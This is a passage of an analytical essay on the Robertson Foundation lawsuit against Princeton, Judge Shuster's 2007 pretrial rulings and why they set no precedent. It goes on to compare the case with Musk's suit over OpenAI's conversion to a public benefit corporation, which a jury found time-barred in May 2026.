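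Much of the disputed money went to research centers and to professors who also belonged to other departments. The family alleged that the foundation paid most of the costs of the Program in Law and Public Affairs, although only one of its fellows had ever taught in the graduate program, and that fellow taught a single course. The family made a similar complaint about the Center for the Study of Democratic Politics. Princeton replied that such centers attract faculty, who in turn attract students, and that the foundation supplied less than 20% of the funding for the school's centers and programs in 2004. That figure is an average and does not refute the family's claim that these two centers relied almost entirely on Robertson money.

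Princeton's main defense was that it had undercharged the foundation. Since 1965 the two had split costs under the Bowen Formula, which the foundation's board had approved. Princeton paid for the graduate program at its pre-gift size, adjusted for inflation, and the foundation paid for the expansion. The certificate allowed the foundation to "maintain and support" the whole school, so Princeton argued that it could have charged for the original program too. It valued these uncharged costs at nearly $210 million. Smaller items, such as the interest the foundation earned because it reimbursed Princeton only at year's end, brought the total to about $235 million.

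The total makes this defense look stronger than it is. Princeton had agreed to pay for the original program, and the board had relied on that arrangement for forty years, so it is hard to justify describing the spending afterwards as a favor that cancels improper charges. Princeton asked the court only to consider the money when judging what was fair, not to order its repayment.

The family's calculations also had problems. McGuire found that Princeton had billed the foundation for buildings and equipment, then billed it again for their depreciation. But Princeton pointed out that the family sought more than $16 million for equipment depreciation after identifying only $1.5 million of equipment purchases charged directly to the foundation. With compound returns, a $10,763 charge from 1965 had become a claim for $788,175.

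Princeton's weakest point was disclosure. In April 2002 Thomas Wright, the university's secretary, warned Shirley Tilghman by email that spending on students outside the school would "greatly upset" the family and that Princeton should disclose it quickly, but it did not. In March 2006 Princeton's lawyers told the court that Wright had misunderstood the accounts, that other endowments had covered the fellowships and that no correction was necessary. A year later the university repaid the $782,375. The sum was tiny compared with $207 million, but the email showed that a senior official expected the family to object to spending that the board had not been told about.

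The larger claim depended on whether article 3 of the certificate covers research that strengthens the school or only training for government. If it covers such research, Princeton could properly charge for much of what McGuire rejected. Otherwise, much of that spending was improper.

### The seven rulings

Judge Neil Shuster decided seven pretrial motions on October 25, 2007, in opinions that ran to 355 pages by both sides' count. Six of the motions asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge grants only when no material fact is in dispute. Denying such a motion leaves the issue for trial and does not decide it in the other side's favor.

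| Motion | Brought by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation may spend realized investment gains | Princeton | Granted |
| A judge, not a jury, should try the case | Princeton | Granted |
| Princeton is and will remain the sole beneficiary | Princeton | Denied |
| Hiring PRINCO, Princeton's investment company, was a valid business judgment | Princeton | Denied |
| Claims about old spending came too late | Princeton | Granted in part |
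| Princeton's trustees should not receive the usual deference | Family | Denied |
| Princeton must repay $17.5 million, with no offsets | Family | Granted for $62,500 |

The fullest account is *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit*, by Princeton University, the defendant. Press reports confirm its main results, but it omits a finding highlighted by the family's lawyer, Ronald Malone, that Princeton owed the foundation fiduciary obligations, "including the duties of loyalty and candor". His remark appears in Ollwerther's *Robertson case cleared for trial*, a report in Princeton's alumni magazine.

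The family and its supporters exaggerated their success more. The family's press release, which National Review (2007) carried, claimed success on "most key issues", and Capital Research Center's *Princeton v. Robertson Donor Intent Case Will Go To Trial* (2007) counted six of the seven rulings as wins for the family. That count cannot be right, because Princeton won two motions outright and the family lost almost everything it asked for in its own two.

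The best ruling for the family was that Princeton could still lose the endowment. Shuster found article 3 "clear and unambiguous" that the money should go only to Princeton. But a court of equity can shape a remedy to fit the wrong, and he would not rule out any remedy before hearing the facts. He added that cutting the foundation's tie to Princeton might be appropriate only for "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances". William Schwartz, a New York trusts lawyer, told the Chronicle that the judge was keeping the power to correct things "if something smells wrong".

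The family had also argued that Princeton had more money than the program needed and that, under cy pres, the surplus should support similar programs elsewhere. Shuster left the claim open but doubted that the doctrine applied, because the family had not yet sufficiently shown "a legal or practical impediment" to the foundation's mission.

Princeton's most valuable win was on the burden of proof. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors' decisions unless someone shows disloyalty, bad faith or lack of care. The family wanted a stricter standard, under which Princeton's four trustees would have had to prove the "entire fairness" of every dealing between the foundation and the university. The family argued that people who answered to Princeton could not judge Princeton's bills impartially.

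Shuster refused, reasoning that the founders had given Princeton control of the board from the beginning and that a supporting organization exists to serve the charity it supports. In his view, as long as spending was "consistent with the Foundation's mission", the foundation benefited as much as the university. The family would therefore have to show a conflict of interest in a particular transaction or prove that an expense fell outside the certificate. But this reasoning applies only to spending within the mission, and the parties disagreed about what the mission was. In this ruling, Shuster declined to presume the trustees disloyal, but he did not decide whether they had read article 3 correctly.

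The judge applied the same rule to the hiring of PRINCO. He saw "no basis" for the family's claim of a disqualifying conflict. In a passage from Princeton University's *Selected excerpts posted from preliminary rulings* (2007), he treated the choice of investment firm as part of the board's "full power to manage the affairs of the corporation". He left open for trial whether the trustees had acted with care and in good faith.

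Princeton defended against claims over older spending by invoking a six-year time limit and laches, which bars a claim when unreasonable delay has harmed the other side's ability to answer it. Witnesses had died, records had disappeared, and William Robertson had sat on the board since 1974. Shuster rejected the family's argument that laches cannot protect a charity. He barred the claims over equipment depreciation, and those over building depreciation before the 1996 fiscal year, because Princeton had disclosed the building charges "in every year". That removed much of the double-billing complaint. For other categories, he needed evidence about what the family had known. The family could therefore still question spending from many years back, as Arenson reported in *Princeton Faces Trial Over Use of Gift Now Worth $880 Million* (2007). Proof of concealment would have helped the family both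 by showing disloyalty and by excusing the delay.

Shuster ruled for Princeton on another large claim, which concerned investment gains. The family wanted to limit spending to dividends and interest, and to make Princeton refund the gains spent since 1992. Malone said that once the foundation began spending gains, "the lid really came off the cookie jar". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Princeton Lawsuit Puts Spotlight on Nonprofit Governance Issue* called the relevant clause hard to parse, but Shuster found it clear.

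The $62,500 was a 1999 payment to a psychology professor that Princeton admitted was a mistake. It was less than 0.4% of the $17.5 million at issue in that motion. Shuster found the family's proof on the rest insufficient at that stage, but he did not reject those claims permanently. He also agreed to consider Princeton's alleged undercharges at trial.

### Why the rulings are not a precedent

A binding precedent is a decision that other courts must follow. In the United States, a higher court's ruling on a point of law binds the lower courts of the same state if the ruling was necessary to the outcome. A trial judge's decision binds the parties to the case, but other judges are free to ignore it, though they may find its reasoning persuasive. Under New Jersey's court rules, unpublished opinions are also not precedent.

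Shuster was a trial judge, and most of what he wrote either postponed a question or commented on one he did not decide. Those comments included his doubts about cy pres and his warning about "egregious and nefarious" conduct. His pretrial rulings were also provisional, since a New Jersey court can revise such rulings until it enters final judgment. The final judgment was a dismissal by agreement, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. Princeton pointed out in a letter to the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review (2007) that the rulings were "not on the facts in the case". Goodwin concluded that the case "did not break new ground" on how a charity should manage a restricted gift over time.

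No later court appears to have cited the rulings. *With Strings Attached* (Fede, 2026), a guide for New Jersey lawyers to enforcing donors' conditions, relies on three appellate decisions and does not mention Robertson.

The most important of the three began in the same county. Bernard and Jeanne Adler had given $50,000 to a Princeton-area animal shelter for rooms for large dogs and older cats. After the shelter merged with another charity and planned a much smaller building elsewhere, the Adlers sued on October 12, 2007, thirteen days before Shuster ruled. The state's Appellate Division ordered a refund. In *Bernard Adler v. SAVE* (2013), Judge Fuentes held that a charity must return a gift if it accepts the money for a particular purpose and then decides on its own not to honor that purpose. The court found no published New Jersey opinion on the question, according to Nonprofit Issues'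 *Court Orders Charity To Return Contribution*, even though the Robertson litigation had ended less than five years earlier.

Unlike Shuster's opinions, Adler is a published appellate decision that New Jersey trial courts must follow. But it would not have resolved the Robertson case. Fuentes limited the holding to living donors who can prove the condition through testimony and other evidence, and the Adlers' wishes were undisputed. Charles and Marie Robertson were both dead by 2002, and Princeton disputed what they had asked it to do.

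## How far the case carries over to OpenAI

*Robertson* has played little visible part in the dispute over OpenAI. The federal judge who heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company did not cite it in her main ruling on donors' rights. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* calls the suit a donor-intent case "with a twist" but does not mention the Robertsons, although the Roundtable had earlier drawn lessons from their case. The comparison appears to have no prominent advocate on either side, so it depends on how closely the facts and the law match.

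### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would fund the research, development and distribution of AI. According to its founding papers, nobody was to profit privately from it, and it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit". By 2017 the founders had begun to worry that donations could not pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities.

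In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which offered investors and employees a capped return. It moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The nonprofit kept voting control, and everyone who held equity had to accept terms tying the company to the mission, as Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* explains. But the cap was so high that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of what remained.

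OpenAI proposed another restructuring in late 2024. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, objected that the plan would transfer control of AGI from a charity to a business. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new version explicitly removed the profit caps.

OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, agreed not to object after winning 20 concessions. The most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), requires the company's directors to put the charitable mission above shareholders' interests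 in decisions about safety and security. The group considered the outcome much better than the first plan but still contrary to the mission. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owned 22.5% of the company in 2026, slightly less than Microsoft did.

### Has the purpose changed?

According to ProMarket, OpenAI argues that the restructuring changed its activities but not its purpose, because the nonprofit would still benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits. OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that the organization needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

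The open letter answers that the charity's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and was never to build it. The charity's critics think it can do that better by controlling the technology than by giving away money earned from it. ProMarket accepts that OpenAI's argument could work for a nonprofit with a general charitable purpose, but not for one with a purpose as distinctive as OpenAI's.

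Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* argues that cy pres would not have permitted the change either. A court can redirect assets when a charity has more than its purpose needs, but OpenAI said it had too little. Investors' dislike of nonprofit constraints does not make the purpose impracticable, since OpenAI could protect humanity without winning the race to AGI. Even if a court did find the purpose impracticable, the new one would have to be as near as possible to the old. The original plan would have left the nonprofit funding health care, education and science, which has little to do with controlling AGI.

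The Robertsons' case shows how demanding the impracticability test is. Judge Shuster doubted that cy pres applied because the family had shown no real obstacle to training people for government. OpenAI would have had the same difficulty meeting the test if it had needed a court's permission. But a charitable corporation's directors can often amend its purposes without doing so, as Goodwin noted when she distinguished a charity's own mission from a restricted gift. OpenAI's statement of purpose had evidently changed already. The 2015 wording was about funding research and sharing technology, while the articles of incorporation quoted in the open letter are about ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The attorneys general negotiated over the restructuring, which left the cy pres argument untested.

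### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. He had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, by the court's count; the Roundtable and 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod* put the figure at $44 million. He claimed that he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial but offered an early trial on the charity claims. She wrote that if Musk's donations had created a trust, the balance of equities "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Geeta Kohli Tewari, a business law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at UCLA, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the problem was still whether Musk had standing to defend the public's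 interest.

OpenAI (2025) raised both objections in a motion for summary judgment that October, and the judge rejected them on January 15, 2026. Her reasoning on standing, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, begins with a 1964 California Supreme Court decision that allowed people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust to sue alongside the attorney general. In 2005 a California appeals court applied the principle to a donor who had endowed a chair in heart surgery research at UCLA. The judge also relied on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow. Its 1959 edition denied standing to donors and their heirs, but the 2012 edition lists the donor among those who may sue. She concluded that California follows the newer rule.

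Musk donated to OpenAI through its fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepted money on OpenAI's behalf, and through donor-advised funds, which own the money and let the donor recommend grants. OpenAI argued that he had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. The judge disagreed, partly because such a rule would leave a large share of charitable trusts without enforcement.

The judge in Musk's suit against OpenAI did not decide whether a trust existed. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general, but the judge held that a donor's condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. A gift to a research hospital for medical research can create one, for example. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions.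 Her approach could help many donors to charities with a single purpose, though other courts are free to reject it.

Timeliness was the other open issue. Musk had three years to sue for fraud and two for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the facts or should have. The order includes most of the dates on which the two sides relied:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects that he is "being swindled" and stops his quarterly gifts of $5 million |
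| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit arm, and he does not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement; Musk asks OpenAI to say that he has no financial interest in the new arm |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and says in public that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| August 2021 | Last date before which discovery would bar the fraud claim |
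| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the full extent before 2023. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had explained the size of the cap or the transfer of assets. Brockman's private notes from 2017 also helped Musk, because Brockman had written that if OpenAI became a for-profit within three months of promising to stay a nonprofit, "then it was a lie".

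The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes course. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that the parties were still disputing part of that question after the trial began, in briefs on whether OpenAI had "solicited" Musk's gifts within the meaning of a statute. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk conceded no contract set the terms of his donations and said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and on the corporate charter.

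On May 18, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The judge and jury were to decide whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had breached it (Fortune, 2026). However, the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

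Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality". Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to focus on the judge's own decision to adopt it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the appeals court will consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable person would have noticed the change. As of early December 2026, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

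### A restricted fund and an organization's purpose

*Robertson* resembles Musk's lawsuit more than OpenAI's restructuring. Musk claimed that OpenAI had misused particular gifts, much as the Robertsons claimed that Princeton had misused one endowment. The restructuring raised the broader issue of what OpenAI as a whole exists to do. Nobody accused Princeton of ceasing to be a university, so the analogy is weak on that issue.

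The purpose clauses are a partial exception. The Robertson Foundation was itself a charitable corporation, and the family and Princeton were arguing over the purpose clause in its certificate, as OpenAI and its critics argue over the one in OpenAI's. Both clauses also use tentative wording. Students "may" prepare for government, and OpenAI would "seek to" share its technology. A court would have some of the same difficulty telling an aspiration from a duty in OpenAI's certificate.

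Musk's evidence of a restriction was weaker than the Robertsons'. Their gift was governed by a written clause, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy could print, while Musk had to rely on emails and OpenAI's own statements to show that his gifts carried conditions. The Robertson gift was also the foundation's whole endowment. Musk was one of OpenAI's largest early donors, but his $38 million is less than 0.3% of the $13.75 billion that Microsoft agreed to invest between 2019 and 2024. Even if he had proved that his gifts were held in trust, he would have had trouble showing that the trust covered everything OpenAI built later.

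### Trustees and a former donor

The analogy is weak on the right to sue. William Robertson and Robert Halligan could sue as trustees of the foundation, but Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, six years before he sued, and had to rely on his rights as a donor. The California order goes further than *Robertson* did on this question. The order would not necessarily help a family like the Robertsons, because the newer Restatement names the donor but not the donor's heirs. Musk could also testify about what he had meant, which Charles and Marie Robertson could not.

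The plaintiffs' mixed motives make the two cases more alike. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that William Robertson met officials from other universities during the suit to learn how they might use the foundation's money, and that Princeton called him unfit to be a trustee. Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, which had joined the suit with separate claims. OpenAI said he sued because he could not control it. A plaintiff with something to gain can still be right about the charity's purpose, but in both cases the defendant could present the suit as an attempt to take it over.

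### Where the money went

The Robertsons did not allege that anyone at Princeton grew rich from the gift. The disputed money paid for professors, research centers and buildings at a nonprofit university. OpenAI's structure, by contrast, was meant to produce private returns. Brockman asked himself in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Microsoft's first three agreements entitled it to returns of up to $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, and the last cap was to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

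Shuster refused to presume Princeton's trustees disloyal, partly because spending within the mission benefited the foundation as much as the university. That reasoning fits a charity created to support another charity, but much less so an organization whose investors and executives stand to gain. This difference weakens the analogy, but it does not help OpenAI, because a court might examine such dealings more strictly.

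OpenAI can answer that outside capital made the charity richer. OPB gives the company's value as $852 billion in May 2026, which would make a 22.5% stake worth about $190 billion on paper. That is an extremely good result if the mission is to have money for good causes, but share value is a poor measure of success if the mission is to control how AGI develops.

### Delay

The closest parallel is that both plaintiffs waited years to sue. William Robertson had sat on the foundation's board for 28 years before he sued, and Musk had known about the for-profit arm for more than five. Both said the other side had hidden the important facts. Shuster's rulings on old spending depended largely on what the family had known, and the Oakland jury faced a similar question about Musk.

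Princeton's secretary had expected the family to object to some of the university's spending. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had a similar thought about OpenAI in 2018, when he read its commercial plans and wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware" of them. Such messages suggest that the donors were not fully informed, but they do not excuse a donor who knew enough to start asking questions.

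The outcomes differed partly because the courts applied different legal tests. Under laches, Shuster could treat each type of spending separately, while Musk faced fixed deadlines and lost his whole case. Gradual change is hard to challenge under either rule, because a donor who sues at the first step may have little to complain about, and one who waits until the change is plain may be too late.

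### The remedies

The Robertsons wanted to move the money from Princeton to a private foundation that they would control. Musk wanted to return OpenAI to what he said it had been. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and award up to $134 billion. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* also lists ending OpenAI's for-profit status among his demands. He wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable side, so on this point his request was less self-serving than the Robertsons'.

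The analogy is weak on remedies, because a court can move an endowment far more easily than it can unwind a company. No outside investor had bought a share of the Robertson Foundation, whereas investors and employees owned more than three-quarters of OpenAI by 2026. Musk also demanded far more relative to his contribution, about 3,500 times what he had given, while the Robertsons sought damages of up to 17 times the original gift in addition to the endowment itself.

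After the Robertson case, James Piereson recommended that donors give in installments they could stop. Musk had tried this with OpenAI. He gave quarterly, stopped in 2017 and told the other founders he would not resume without a firm commitment. Altman and Brockman assured him they supported the nonprofit structure, and he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. Withholding donations gave him leverage only while OpenAI needed his money, and Microsoft soon offered far more.

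### The attorneys general

New Jersey's attorney general took no prominent part in the *Robertson* case, as Jack Siegel complained, and the family had to pay for enforcement itself. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general of two states negotiated over the restructuring before it took effect. This difference is one of the strongest reasons not to treat *Robertson* as a guide to OpenAI, because much of the argument for letting the family sue was that no public official would act.

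Public enforcement also achieved more than the private suit in OpenAI's case, the reverse of what happened in Robertson. The Robertsons' suit produced a $50 million foundation, while public enforcement produced nothing visible. Musk's suit won him no remedy, but the attorneys general obtained terms that bind OpenAI's directors on safety. His suit may have strengthened their position, because it was pending throughout the negotiations and the judge had said in March 2025 that the charity claims deserved an early trial. We cannot tell from the timing alone how much it mattered.
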